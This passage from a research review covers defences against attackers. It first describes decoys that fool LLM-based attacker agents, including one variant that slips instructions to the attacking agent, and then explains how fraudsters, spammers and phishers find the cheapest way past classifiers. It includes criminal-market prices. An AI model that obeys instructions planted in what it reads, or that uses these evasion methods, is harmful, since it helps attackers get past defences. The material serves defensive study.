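|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the application | 78.5 | 24% | 84% |
| Also convince the attacker that the application can't be hacked | 101.9 | 45% | 84% |
| Also slip instructions to the attacking agent into the responses | 49.1 | 50% | 62% |

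The second instruction kept attackers busy for longer but made them more suspicious. A defender who wants to study an intruder's methods may accept this, but one who wants the decoy to stay hidden should not.

### Protecting a real target

Unlike these tests, *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) included a real machine for the decoys to protect. Claude Opus 4.8 read the source code of each web application and planned decoy pages, fake credentials and hints leading to them. A separate program watched the traffic. When a visitor touched a decoy or attacked a part of the application that the plan had marked as risky, the program redirected all of that visitor's further requests to an isolated copy of the application.

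The defence cut the number of applications that an attacker based on Claude Opus 4.8 broke into from 26 of 40 to 5. ARTEX, an attack framework that criminals and spies used in 2026, broke into 20 of 40 without the defence and none with it, although only 31 of its defended runs were valid. On 20 new applications, the defence reduced ARTEX's break-ins from 15 to none. ARTEX's attacks often still worked, but they hit the copy instead of the real application.

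Over two versions of the defence, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks, including five in which it had correctly identified something else as a decoy. The Opus attacker never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs, yet the defence still kept it out of most of the applications. A decoy can therefore protect a target without convincing the intruder, as long as the intruder touches it or gives itself away in some other way. It is unclear how much the decoys contributed, because Roh and colleagues didn't test a defence that only blocked the visitors the program had identified.

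*AgentSnare* (2026) takes an approach closer to a GAN. It uses simulated attacks to train a small language model to generate fake files and database records whenever an intruder explores a part of the decoy that doesn't exist yet. A separate program stores what the model has generated so that the decoy stays consistent. Roh and colleagues report that AI agents facing AgentSnare never exploited the real target in 15 tasks, although it remained reachable throughout.

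Even ordinary decoys can take up much of an AI agent's time. In *Perry* (2025), an attacker based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet directed about 90% of its commands at them. It stole data in two of ten trials without decoys and in none of the ten trials of each kind of decoy defence. However, two successes are too few to show that the decoys prevented theft.

### Does fooling a discriminator predict fooling an intruder?

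If a discriminator can tell decoys from real machines, an intruder who sees the same features could learn to do so too. But decoys that fool the discriminator may not fool an intruder, because the discriminator may be a poor one and it uses only the features that its designers encoded. The discriminator that Gabrys and colleagues trained, for example, received operating systems, ports and services, but no response times.

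Some automatic measures agree with human judgement. *SoK* describes a test in which five graduate students rated over 1,400 responses that GPT-3.5 had written to shell commands. The students found 52% convincing, and a numerical measure of similarity to the real system's response predicted their ratings well. But they judged one response at a time, whereas an intruder sees dozens and may need only one unconvincing response to recognize the decoy.

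Over whole attacks, the relationship is weaker. The five models that Vero and colleagues tested passed between 71% and 98% of the functional tests for the applications they imitated, and neither this nor their speed had a clear connection with how often agents recognised them. Storing and reusing old responses cut one model's typical response time from 0.6 to 0.2 seconds, but agents then recognised it 79% of the time instead of 50%. (The agents did often give slow responses as a reason for suspicion.)

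An automatic measure can also be circular. *PHANTOM* (Weinberg, 2026) generated 32 fake credentials and configuration files by filling templates with an organisation's own domain, service and database names. It reports 100% "human acceptance" for these files, compared with 6.2% for generic templates, but no people took part. A formula calculated the score, mainly by rewarding the organisation-specific names that the generator had inserted. The score therefore shows that the generator works as designed, but doesn't measure whether anyone would believe the files.

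A good discriminator probably predicts the behaviour of an informed intruder much better than that of a naive one. In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran the same AI attacker with two prompts against standard honeypots, which no learning method had generated. One prompt left the agent to interpret what it found, while the other explained known signs of honeypots. The explanation raised identification from 19% to 97%, with false alarms on the real service at 0.7%, although the signs turned up about equally often under both prompts. The gap between 97% and 0.7% implies a TV of roughly 0.96 or more. The honeypots were therefore almost perfectly distinguishable under either prompt, but the uninformed agents usually failed to recognise them. A defender who tested a decoy only against such agents would greatly overestimate how well it deceives.

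A discriminator also examines every object it receives, whereas an intruder may never look at the decoy. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) had a small AI agent try to extract records from a server that leaked a real access key. The agent took the key and ignored the decoys elsewhere on the server, so their realism made no difference. Ghifiardi then replaced the leaked key with a fake one that raised an alarm when used. This caught another small model in 19 of 20 sessions, and none of the 20 obtained the records. Closing the leak without adding a decoy also stopped all 20 attempts, so the fake key's contribution was to identify the intruder. In a later trial, the fake key also caught a legitimate AI agent that used it instead of the valid key it already had.

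## How is the cost of changing features put into the attacker's problem?

When every change to an object has a cost, the attacker wants the lowest-cost version that the classifier accepts. The cost of that version is the object's *minimal evasion cost*. Lowd and Meek studied a spammer who has to find this version by querying the filter. The spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, and can submit any other message, but learns only whether it gets through.

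The cost of a message x depends on how far it differs from a, the advertisement that the spammer would most like to send:

c(a, x) = Σᵢ pᵢ · |xᵢ − aᵢ|.

Here pᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. Trying every combination of changes would take exponentially many queries, so Lowd and Meek looked for methods that need only polynomially many in the number of features.

### Finding the cheapest message with few queries

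If the classifier is linear and each feature can take any value, the attacker can evade it at the lowest cost by changing only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost. Changing any other feature would cost more for the same effect on the score. The attacker knows the costs but has to discover the weights.

To do this, the spammer takes the blocked message and changes its features one by one to match the accepted message. At some point the verdict flips, so the feature changed last must have a nonzero weight. The spammer then adjusts that feature to bring the message to a known distance from the threshold. From there, the spammer changes each of the other features in turn until the verdict flips again. A feature that needs a smaller change has a larger weight. Lowd and Meek proved that this method gets as close to the minimal evasion cost as the spammer likes, with polynomially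 many queries.

Features with only two values, such as whether a word is present, are harder. Even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so there is probably no fast method that always works. But the spammer doesn't need to know this about every word. If all changes cost the same, a simple procedure finds a message that costs at most twice the minimum. It starts from the accepted message and keeps undoing changes, or replacing two changes with one, as long as the filter still accepts the result. If some acceptable message needed fewer than half as many changes, one of its changes would do more to get the message accepted than the two weakest current changes combined, so the procedure could still replace those two with it.

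Lowd and Meek tested this on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. Over half the time, the disguise cost at most 17% more than the minimum, and it never cost more than 50% extra. But it took many queries. Against one filter, a spammer who could use 23,000 English words typically changed 23 of them and sent 261,000 queries. With only the 1,000 most common words, the spammer changed 34 and sent 25,000. (These figures leave out the 16% of attempts on this filter in which the spammer never found a feature that flipped the verdict.)

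*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory to classifiers whose blocked or accepted inputs form a convex set, one where a straight line between any two members stays inside the set. It showed that the attacker doesn't have to reconstruct the classifier's boundary, which can take exponentially many queries. Suppose the blocked set is convex. With the cost formula above, the inputs within a given budget form a diamond, and each corner represents spending the whole budget on one feature. If the filter blocks every corner, it must block everything inside the diamond too. The attacker can therefore test whether a budget is large enough with two queries per feature, and narrow down the minimum by repeating the test with different budgets.

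In these cases the attacker needs to change only one feature, because that feature can be moved as far as necessary. But a spammer can remove a word only once, and a fraudster can replace a new account with an old one only once, so a real attacker often has to combine several changes.

### What a distance leaves out

If every feature has a weight of 1, Lowd and Meek's cost is the *L1 distance*, the sum of the absolute differences between two feature vectors. Giving features different weights makes the cost more realistic. But the formula still assumes that raising a feature costs the same as lowering it, that twice the change costs twice as much, and that every feature is a number.

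The cost of changing a feature can depend on the direction of the change, and it is not always proportional to the size of the change. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, point out that removing a digital signature from malware is easier than adding one from Microsoft. Credit scores are an example where cost isn't proportional to size. Some borrowers pay a person with excellent credit to share it with them, which is called piggybacking. Kireev and colleagues assume for illustration that each such deal costs $10,000 and moves a score halfway to the maximum of 1. Raising a score from 0.5 to 0.75 then costs the same as raising it from 0.9 to 0.95, although the first change is five times as large.

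For a categorical feature, such as the provider of an email address, programs commonly use *one-hot encoding*, which represents each provider as a list with a 1 in that provider's position and 0s everywhere else. The L1 distance between any two providers is then 2. Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings*, estimate that a Yahoo address costs $0.12 and an EarthLink address $50, because it requires an internet subscription. New customers can't get an rr.com address.

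A distance also has no natural unit. If the cost is in dollars, one can subtract it from what the attacker stands to gain.

### Attackers with a budget and attackers who want a profit

In their study of tabular data, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2023, Kireev and colleagues let each feature have its own price for every change of value. As in the phishing example, the cost of a whole disguise is the sum of these prices:

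c(x, x′) = Σᵢ cᵢ(xᵢ, x′ᵢ).

A *cost-bounded* attacker has a fixed budget B for each object x and looks for a feasible x′ that the classifier accepts, with c(x, x′) ≤ B. The budget is the same for a $10 fraud as for a $1,000 one.

A *utility-bounded* attacker also considers the gain g(x), for example the amount of a fraudulent payment, and attacks only if the profit reaches a chosen margin τ:

g(x) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ.

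This is the same as c(x, x′) ≤ g(x) − τ, so the utility-bounded attacker has a separate budget for each object, which is larger for more valuable objects. In both cases, an attack is possible exactly when the minimal evasion cost is within the budget.

In an invented example, a detector flags any account with a score above 4. A fraudster's account scores 8 because of three suspicious features. Feature A adds 4 to the score and costs $50 to remove, B adds 2 and costs $5, and C adds 2 and costs $10. The fraudster would gain $40 from a successful attack.

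| Features removed | Score | Verdict | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | Flagged | $0 | $0 |
| B | 6 | Flagged | $5 | −$5 |
| C | 6 | Flagged | $10 | −$10 |
| A | 4 | Accepted | $50 | −$10 |
| B and C | 4 | Accepted | $15 | +$25 |

Removing A takes the fewest changes, but removing B and C is the cheapest way to pass. It leaves a profit of $25, which is enough for a fraudster who requires a margin of $20 but not for one who requires $30.

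If the fraudster can't change B, removing C alone leaves the score at 6, so the fraudster has to remove A to evade detection and would lose $10. A cost-bounded attacker with a budget of $60 would still go ahead, but a utility-bounded attacker would not. If the gain were $80, the attack would be profitable again.

Some defenders now try to reduce the attacker's profit directly. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) presents a detector that looks for destinations where many suspicious accounts send their money, because spreading the money over many destinations is expensive. An informed fraudster could still evade it, for example by mixing in harmless traffic, but this would lower the return on the fraud.

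### Searching for a cheap disguise

With three features, a fraudster can list every option. With 28 features of two values each, there are about 268 million. Kireev and colleagues therefore treat the feasible versions of an object as points in a network. A link joins two versions that differ in one feature, and its length is the price of that change. An attack is a path from the original object to a version that the classifier accepts. (Allagan and colleagues describe phishing in the same way and calculate the shortest path exactly.)

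The attack by Kireev and colleagues is *greedy*, meaning that at each step it makes the change that moves the score furthest per dollar. This requires access to the classifier's scores, whereas Lowd and Meek's spammer saw only the verdicts. In the account example, removing B lowers the score by 0.4 per dollar, C by 0.2 and A by 0.08. The search removes B, then C, and stops at the lowest cost, $15.

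A greedy search can overpay because it never reconsiders a step. If C cost $60, the cheapest disguise would be to remove A alone for $50. The search would still remove B first and then A, for a total of $55. With a budget of $50, it would miss the successful attack.

In practice, the greedy attack usually found deceptive inputs that cost little or no more than necessary. Kireev and colleagues compared it with an exhaustive search on card-fraud data. Against a neural network, its deceptive inputs cost 1.03 times the minimum on average. Across all the models, the median deceptive input cost the minimum, but the average was 1.8 times the minimum because a few cost over 100 times as much as necessary. The greedy attack also succeeded more often, and at lower cost, than a version of projected gradient descent adapted to account for the cost of changing features.

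The cost of changing features covers only the changes in the final deceptive input and leaves out the search for it, which can take thousands of queries. This is reasonable if queries are free. If each query required a real payment with a stolen card, the search could cost far more than the changes themselves.

### What the attacks earned

Kireev and colleagues used three collections of data. They took prices partly from illegal online markets, and also measured how accurate a classifier remains without any of the features that the attacker can change:

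| Task | Changeable features and their prices | Accuracy with all features | Accuracy without the changeable ones | Accuracy of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting bots among 3,400 Twitter accounts | Likes and retweets per tweet ($0.025), tweets and replies ($2) | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
| Detecting fraud in 600,000 card transactions | Device ($0.10), email provider ($0.20), card type ($20) | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
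| Predicting default for 300,000 home-loan applicants | 28 of 33 features, such as phone details ($10), car ownership ($100) and education ($1,000) | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |

Successful attacks on undefended card-fraud models earned an average of about $10 to $125, depending on the model. The most profitable target was a neural network, which accepted nearly every transaction after the attacker made suitable changes. For home loans, the average profit was between $400,000 and $600,000.

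These figures probably exaggerate what a criminal would earn, so the study is better evidence that attacks can be profitable than of how large the profits would be. Kireev and colleagues counted the whole transaction or loan as gain and subtracted nothing for the risk of getting caught, although they mention that one could. All three changes to a card transaction cost a total of only $20.30, so the profits mainly reflect the sizes of the transactions.

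Ignoring every feature that an attacker can change barely reduces accuracy in detecting Twitter bots, so a more complicated defence would be pointless there. The same restriction removes about a quarter of the card-fraud model's advantage over guessing, and more than two thirds of the home-loan model's. A lender therefore has good reason to keep using features that applicants could falsify, as long as falsifying them is expensive.

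### Training against an attacker who pays

Cost-aware training is meant to keep some of the information that changeable features carry. It works like ordinary adversarial training, except that the simulated attacker has a budget B instead of a limit on distance.

The greedy search can take seconds for each object, which is too slow for training because training needs huge numbers of them. Kireev and colleagues instead let the program use impossible in-between values, such as an email address that is 70% Gmail and 30% Yahoo, so that it can follow gradients. After each step, a projection brings the total cost back within the budget. For a categorical feature, the program uses the cost of the cheapest change, whichever value it moves to. The simulated attacker therefore has all of the real attacker's options and some extra ones.

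For a utility-bounded attacker, g(x) − τ replaces B. The classifier then gets the most protection where a mistake would be most expensive.

Training worked well when the defender assumed the right kind of attacker. Cost-bounded attackers profited only if they spent more than the assumed budget. On the home-loan data, training against attackers who demand a profit of $1 million cut the attackers' success rate by 40% without reducing accuracy. Assuming a very low budget gave little protection, since an attacker with $1,000 still made a large profit when the defender had trained for a budget of $10.

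Training against the wrong kind of attacker could make things worse. On home loans, assuming a single budget for every applicant barely helped against utility-bounded attackers, who will spend much more on a large loan than on a small one. When the assumed budget was $4,000, these attackers made a higher average profit than they did against the undefended model. This average covers only successful attacks, so it can rise just because training stops attacks on small loans but not those on large ones, which a lender most needs to stop.

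The reverse mistake was less serious, because training against utility-bounded attackers also made the models more robust to cost-bounded ones. Kireev and colleagues therefore recommend this training to defenders who don't know the attacker's aims. Its benefit is less predictable if the attacker can change the gain too. When fraudsters could also raise the transaction amount, every trained model did better than the undefended one, but stricter training didn't reliably give more protection.

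### What later work found

Later in 2023, a follow-up by Kireev and colleagues improved the training by using the price of each specific change. If training assumes that every email address costs as little as the cheapest one, the classifier learns to ignore the email provider. A classifier trained with separate prices can still treat an address from an expensive or closed provider as a sign of honesty, because a fraudster is unlikely to have one. The new method was more accurate and more robust than the earlier one at every budget tested.

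The follow-up also extended this protection to decision trees, which often do better than neural networks on tabular data but have no gradient to follow. A neural network first learns a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each value of a feature while simulated attackers try to fool it. The method then merges values with very similar embeddings, so that a tree trained on them in the ordinary way can't tell them apart. These are the results for LightGBM, a widely used program that combines many trees:

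| Data | Attacker's budget | Ordinary training: accuracy without attack | Ordinary training: accuracy under attack | With robust embeddings: accuracy without attack | With robust embeddings: accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | $10 | 81.2% | 53.9% | 79.3% | 78.5% |
| Bank applications | $1 | 74.1% | 49.2% | 68.1% | 67.5% |
| Simulated card purchases | $100 | 83.1% | 69.9% | 79.6% | 72.5% |

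On card fraud, the defence stopped almost all attacks but lowered accuracy by two points. It was much less effective on the simulated purchases.

Other researchers have tried to avoid setting prices by hand. In *CaFA*, Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) argue that monetary prices for one kind of data can't be applied to another. Their attack limits the change in each numerical feature to a small share of its range, then tries to change as few features as possible. It also learns from the data which combinations of features are realistic. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) describes another later attack, CAA, which combines a gradient method with a search and runs up to five times faster than the search alone.

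Automatic measures like the one in CaFA make it easier to test many classifiers in the same way. But like distances, they can misjudge how much money a change costs the attacker. For example, an attack that minimises the number of changes would remove feature A from the fraudster's account for $50, even though removing B and C instead would cost $15. A defender therefore still needs prices to work out whether fraud is profitable.

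### Where the prices come from

Attackers know roughly what it costs to change a feature because they have to pay for it, but defenders have to estimate the cost. Some prices are easy to find because criminals advertise them. Both studies led by Kireev put the cost of a stolen Visa or MasterCard at about $20. The follow-up puts a fake payslip at $10. It also estimates the cost of making purchases in another city, based on a travel price of $0.10 per kilometre.

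Researchers now measure prices for fake accounts every day. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced an index of the price of passing the text-message check that most platforms require for a new account. The index covers more than 500 platforms and 197 countries. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025), the average price over a year was $4.93 in Japan, $0.26 in the United States and $0.08 in Russia.

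The defender still has to work out which price applies. Facebook users don't normally see where an account was registered, so an attacker who targets Americans can buy accounts from whichever country is cheapest. WhatsApp and Telegram show the phone number, so the attacker may need a local one. Before national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram. The price also depends on how often verification works. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large provider and over 90% with another. If an attacker pays for failures too, $0.10 attempts that work 21% of the time cost about $0.48 per successful verification.

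If changes to features have no market price, a rough ranking of their costs can help. Chen and colleagues suggest rating the cost of increasing and of decreasing each feature separately as negligible, low, medium or high. They used such ratings to train detectors of spam links on Twitter, and evading the best one cost 10.6 times as much as evading an ordinary detector. However, they had to try 19 versions, and allowing for larger feature changes during training didn't always make a detector more robust.

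### Why a lower bound is enough, and when it is not

Kireev and colleagues show that a defender needs only a lower bound on the cost of each disguise. If no estimate exceeds the true cost, every disguise the attacker can afford is also within budget at the estimated costs. A classifier that resists every disguise within budget at the estimated costs therefore resists every disguise the attacker can afford.

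For example, suppose the owner of the account detector has made B impossible to change and estimates that removing A costs at least $50. If removing A really costs $70, the fraudster still has no reason to attack. If it costs $30, the estimate was too high, and the fraudster makes a $10 profit.

The argument also requires an upper bound on the attacker's budget or gain. The detector's owner is safe if the fraudster can use an account to steal at most $40, but not if the fraudster can use it to steal $80.

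Adding up a lower bound for each feature can also give too high a total. Someone who buys an old social media account gets its age, followers and post history in one purchase. Attacks can share costs too. The Cambridge researchers note that one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms, so charging its full price to each fake account would overestimate the cost. The defender needs a lower bound on the cost of the cheapest way to get all the features together.

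Very low estimates of the cost of changing features are safe but make the classifier less useful. If the estimated cost is zero, the classifier has to ignore every changeable feature, which reduces the home-loan model's accuracy from 68.0% to 55.6%.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023) point out in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* that low estimates of cost can do further damage if honest people also respond to the classifier. Suppose a lender thinks that anyone can easily add 10 points to a credit score, and so raises the pass mark by 10. If applicants can add only 3, the lender will turn away many who would have repaid. A lower bound on cost still keeps out dishonest applicants, but it no longer ensures that the classifier makes good decisions overall.

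Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld proved that, for any error in the relative costs, there are data on which a linear classifier that makes no mistakes under the assumed costs does no better than guessing under the true ones. The harm may be smaller on real data, but they found that small errors could also be harmful with bell-shaped data, especially errors about the lowest costs. If each unit of a change costs one cent instead of two, an attacker with $10 can make 1,000 units of it instead of 500. A one-cent error makes almost no difference when a unit costs $100, so a defender should estimate the lowest costs most carefully.

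## Can a better classifier raise the price of evasion?

A phishing detector that classifies ordinary websites more accurately isn't necessarily more expensive to evade. Allagan and colleagues compared four detectors trained on the thirty-feature website data described earlier. One was logistic regression, a linear classifier that converts its score into a probability. The others (a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and XGBoost) combine many decision trees, so they can learn how features interact. The comparison used 300 phishing sites that were not in the training data and that all four detectors had caught.

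The costs follow the basic schedule from the first section. Raising a feature by one level, from −1 to 0 or from 0 to +1, costs 1 for *surface features*, such as the certificate and the page's links, which the phisher controls directly. It costs 3 for features such as the length of the domain's registration, and 4 for *infrastructure features*, such as the domain's age and traffic. The phisher can raise features but not lower them.

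The search for the cheapest disguise is exact, unlike the greedy search in the previous section. The program keeps a list of versions of the site, sorted by cost, and starts with only the unaltered site. It takes the cheapest version off the list and submits it to the detector. If the detector flags it, the program adds every version with one more upgrade to the list and repeats. Because the program tries versions in order of cost, the first one the detector accepts is the cheapest that evades detection. The program stops when the cost would exceed 18.

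The table includes the *AUC*, the probability that a detector rates a random phishing site as more suspicious than a random legitimate one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Accuracy | AUC | Median minimal evasion cost | Share of changes that involved the three most-changed features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.7% | 0.979 | 2 | 96% |
| Random forest | 95.0% | 0.993 | 2 | 84% |
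| Gradient-boosted trees | 95.3% | 0.990 | 2 | 89% |
| XGBoost | 96.5% | 0.995 | 2 | 82% |

XGBoost made about half as many errors as logistic regression, but the median cost of evading it was the same. When the phisher could spend 2, enough for a day or two of work, the gradient-boosted detector still caught 22% of the sites. It caught only 2% when the phisher could spend 4, and with a budget of 18, every site got past every detector. Most of the changes involved a few surface features. For gradient-boosted trees, these were the page's links, its certificate and the address where its forms send what visitors type.

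Real phishers can't submit unlimited versions of a site, but this limit did little to protect the detectors. When Allagan and colleagues limited a greedy search to 50 queries, the share of sites that a phisher could not disguise at a cost of 2 rose by at most 8 percentage points.

The median depends almost entirely on the cost of changing surface features. Doubling that cost raised the median from 2 to 4, and quadrupling it raised the median to 8. Halving or doubling the cost of changing infrastructure features left the median at 2, because the cheapest disguises rarely changed those features. This fits Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's finding that errors about the lowest costs matter most.

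The data are old and lack signals that newer detectors can use, such as a page's visual similarity to a well-known login page, so the figures may not apply to current detectors.

### What the cost-floor proposition proves

Allagan and colleagues explain the shared median with a proposition about the *cost floor*, c_min, which is the lowest price of any single change. Suppose that, for a fraction α of the phishing sites a detector catches, one change at that price is enough to evade it. Then:

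share of caught sites with minimal evasion cost ≤ c_min is at least α.

If α is ½ or more, the median cost is therefore at most c_min.

Each site in that fraction has a disguise that costs c_min, so its minimal evasion cost is at most c_min. If these sites make up at least half of all the caught sites, the median minimal evasion cost is also at most c_min.

Allagan and colleagues conclude that no classifier can raise these costs above the floor unless the features or the prices change. This goes further than the proof, because α depends on the classifier. The three-feature detector in the first section gave weight to the certificate, the links and the domain's age, and the phisher could evade it for 4. If the detector gave the certificate and the links zero weight, the phisher would have to raise the domain's age to +1, which costs 8, even though the website's features and their prices would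 be the same.

Training can reduce a feature's influence without making the classifier ignore it entirely, which would arguably amount to removing it. Cost-aware training is designed to do this, and it greatly raised the cost of evading Chen and colleagues' best Twitter spam detector.

The proposition doesn't explain the median of 2 either. With all thirty features, the lowest cost is 1 and the measured α is 0.31, so the proposition implies only that at least 31% of the sites can evade detection at a cost of 1. It does determine the median for a set of seven surface features, where α is 0.62 and the median is 1.

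The only evidence that the choice of classifier matters little is therefore this measurement on one dataset. All four detectors learned from the same sites, and their training rewarded only accuracy, so it isn't surprising that they came to rely on the same informative features, which are easy for an attacker to change.

The need to accept legitimate sites limits how far any classifier can raise the price of evasion. Suppose a phisher can spend c to give a site exactly the same features as some legitimate site. A detector that accepts the legitimate site must also accept the disguised one. To raise the price of evasion above c, the detector would have to flag every legitimate site that the phisher could imitate for c or less. A defender who tolerates enough false alarms can make evasion as expensive as the features allow, so the practical question is how much accuracy the defender would lose.

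### Dropping the cheap features

Allagan and colleagues also trained detectors on eight features, mostly infrastructure but including the certificate. XGBoost's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 90.4%, and the median evasion cost stayed at 2. At least 97% of the lowest-cost disguises against each of the four detectors now started by changing the certificate, so keeping that one low-cost feature cancelled the benefit of dropping the others.

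Smaller feature sets did help under the stricter schedule from the first section, in which infrastructure features can never reach +1. With the eight features, the three tree-based detectors caught 17 to 19% of the sites even when the phisher could spend 18. The certificates of these sites already scored +1, so the phisher had no low-cost improvement left to make. The median cost of evasion for the other sites was still 2. Logistic regression didn't benefit, and neither did any detector that used all thirty features.

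This gain depends on phishers being unable to get good infrastructure. A phisher who breaks into an established website immediately gets an old domain and its traffic. None of the six feature sets in the study excluded every feature that is easy to change, so it is unclear how much accuracy a defender would lose by excluding them all.

### When the attacker substitutes another feature

Removing features can also make evasion easier. Li and Vorobeychik (2014), in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, point out that a spammer can often replace one feature with another that does the same job, such as by writing "cash" instead of "money" or misspelling "clearance" as "claerance". Lowd and Meek's cost formula treats this as deleting one word and adding an unrelated one, so it overestimates the spammer's cost. When Li and Vorobeychik allowed for such substitutions in simulated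 attacks on a filter trained on Enron emails, the cost of the attacks was much lower.

Designers often drop features that add little accuracy. Suppose a spam filter checks for "money" but not "cash", because "cash" was rare in the training data. If a spammer replaces "money" with "cash", the filter misses the word but the reader still gets the message. If the filter had checked for both words, the swap might not have helped the spammer.

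Li and Vorobeychik trained four kinds of classifier on between 5 and 1,000 words from the Enron emails. The number of words that gave the fewest errors tended to be higher when a spammer was trying to evade the filter. In a separate experiment, they trained classifiers against simulated attackers, and the classifiers used more features as the attackers' query budget grew.

These results are compatible with dropping features that are easy to change. A feature that a phisher can easily set to any value adds little protection against that phisher. But dropping a rare synonym gives the spammer a substitute that the filter can't detect.

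A defender can also merge equivalent features. If a single feature records whether a message contains "money", "cash" or a misspelling of either, replacing one with another has no effect. Merging features often worked much better on the Enron emails than two earlier methods designed for adversarial settings, but it did relatively poorly on another collection of emails.

Merging requires someone to know which features are equivalent. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) describes a way to learn this from examples of attacks on malware detectors. If malware authors replace one file-opening command with another, the count of the first command falls by one and the count of the second rises by one, so their sum doesn't change. The method, called ERDALT, looks for sums like this that none of the example attacks can lower. With ERDALT, 96% of malware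 samples resisted all the test attacks, compared with 82% for an ordinary neural network, and AUC was slightly higher, at 0.930 compared with 0.916.

### Detectors whose score cannot fall

Malware authors can easily add harmless content to a program, but removing the parts that do the damage defeats the purpose. A *monotone* detector takes advantage of this difference. Its suspicion score f never falls when features rise:

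if xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ for every feature i, then f(x) ≤ f(x′).

Suppose an attacker turns program P into P′, using only changes that can't lower any feature. No feature of P′ is lower than in P, so the score of P′ is at least as high as that of P. If the detector flagged P, it also flags P′, however many of these changes the attacker makes. To evade the detector, the attacker has to lower a feature, so the minimal evasion cost is at least the minimum cost of lowering one.

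The features have to suit this argument, so Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, sorted them by the direction in which an attacker can easily change them. They kept features that are easy to raise but hard to lower, such as whether a program uses a particular library. They reversed features that are easy to lower but hard to raise, so that one feature, for example, is 1 if a program *lacks* a signature from a particular trusted company. They dropped features that are easy to change in both directions, such as the internet addresses that a program contacts. This left eight of the original 13 feature categories.

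A monotone detector would do little against the phisher in Allagan and colleagues' study. The phisher can easily change the certificate in both directions, so the detector's designers would have to drop that feature.

Gimenez and colleagues also proved that, conversely, any detector that resists a given set of changes is equivalent to a monotone detector on suitable features. The verdict itself can serve as the feature, because no permitted change can turn it from "malicious" to "benign". Requiring monotonicity therefore doesn't exclude any robust detector, but the proof gives little help in finding good features.

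### How much accuracy a monotone detector loses

Incer and colleagues tested their detector on programs that appeared after its training data. It caught 61.9% of the malware with a false alarm rate of 1.0%, while an ordinary detector using all the features caught 74.6% at 0.9%. The lower detection rate comes from both the dropped features and the monotonicity.

Gimenez and colleagues' results make it easier to separate the two. They ran eight automated attacks on 200 malware samples that each detector had caught, with a limit of one minute per attack. These are the results for gradient-boosted trees:

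| Features | Detector | AUC | Samples that resisted every attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard set of several thousand | Ordinary | 0.975 | 75.0% |
| Standard set of several thousand | Monotone | 0.927 | 73.5% |
| Standard set without features that example attacks had lowered | Ordinary | 0.938 | 100% |
| Standard set without features that example attacks had lowered | Monotone | 0.867 | 100% |
| 40 chosen by hand as hard to change | Ordinary | 0.923 | 99.0% |
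| 40 chosen by hand as hard to change | Monotone | 0.762 | 100% |

On the standard features, monotonicity reduced accuracy and didn't make the detector more robust. Some of these features are proportions, which an attacker can lower by adding content. If a certain byte makes up 10% of a file, doubling the file's size by appending other bytes cuts its share to 5%.

Dropping the vulnerable features was more effective. A random forest without them resisted every attack, and its AUC fell only from 0.962 to 0.952. Removal probably worked better here than in the phishing study because so many informative features remained. But the example attacks and the test attacks seem to have come from the same software package, so a new kind of attack might still succeed. With the 40 features chosen by hand, monotonicity lowered AUC by 0.161 to stop the last 1% of evasions. That is a large loss for a defender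 who expects only automated attacks like these, though the monotone detector's guarantee also covers additions that nobody has tried yet.

Newer designs lose less. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) studied Android malware, where attackers copy pieces of harmless apps into malicious ones. Many detectors add up the evidence from all of an app's features, so enough harmless evidence can outweigh the malicious evidence. The paper's detector, MalSets, computes 200 numbers for each feature and keeps the highest value of each number across the app. If one malicious feature gives a value of 0.9, adding a thousand harmless features with values of 0.1 leaves the maximum at 0.9. The final score gives none of these maximums a negative weight, so adding features can't lower the score.

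None of five kinds of attack evaded MalSets, even when the attacker knew the model and could add 100 pieces of code. The same attacker evaded an unconstrained version about 96.5% of the time. The protection lowered the detector's F1 by about a fifth, from 48.1 to 38.4. F1 is high only if a detector catches most malware and most of its alarms are correct. Three other monotone detectors in the comparison lost between 23% and 65% of their F1.

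The ordinary version is better if few attackers disguise their malware. Herzog and colleagues simulated attackers who disguised all of it, while analysts labelled 400 uncertain apps a month to retrain the detectors. In that simulation, the unconstrained version's F1 fell to 36.7, slightly below that of MalSets. It fell to 30.3 when attackers kept disguising an app until the detector misclassified it with such high confidence that analysts were unlikely to check it.

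Part of the loss is unavoidable for a given set of features. When the detector recorded only 10,000 features, for 32% of the malware, at least one harmless app had every feature the malware had. An attacker could add features to make such malware look exactly like the harmless app, so a monotone detector must either miss the malware or flag the app. Phishing detectors face the same limit with legitimate websites. When the detector could read every feature, the share fell to 3%, and F1 rose from 35.0 to 38.4. Better features can therefore make evasion harder and also improve accuracy.

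### Running both kinds of detector

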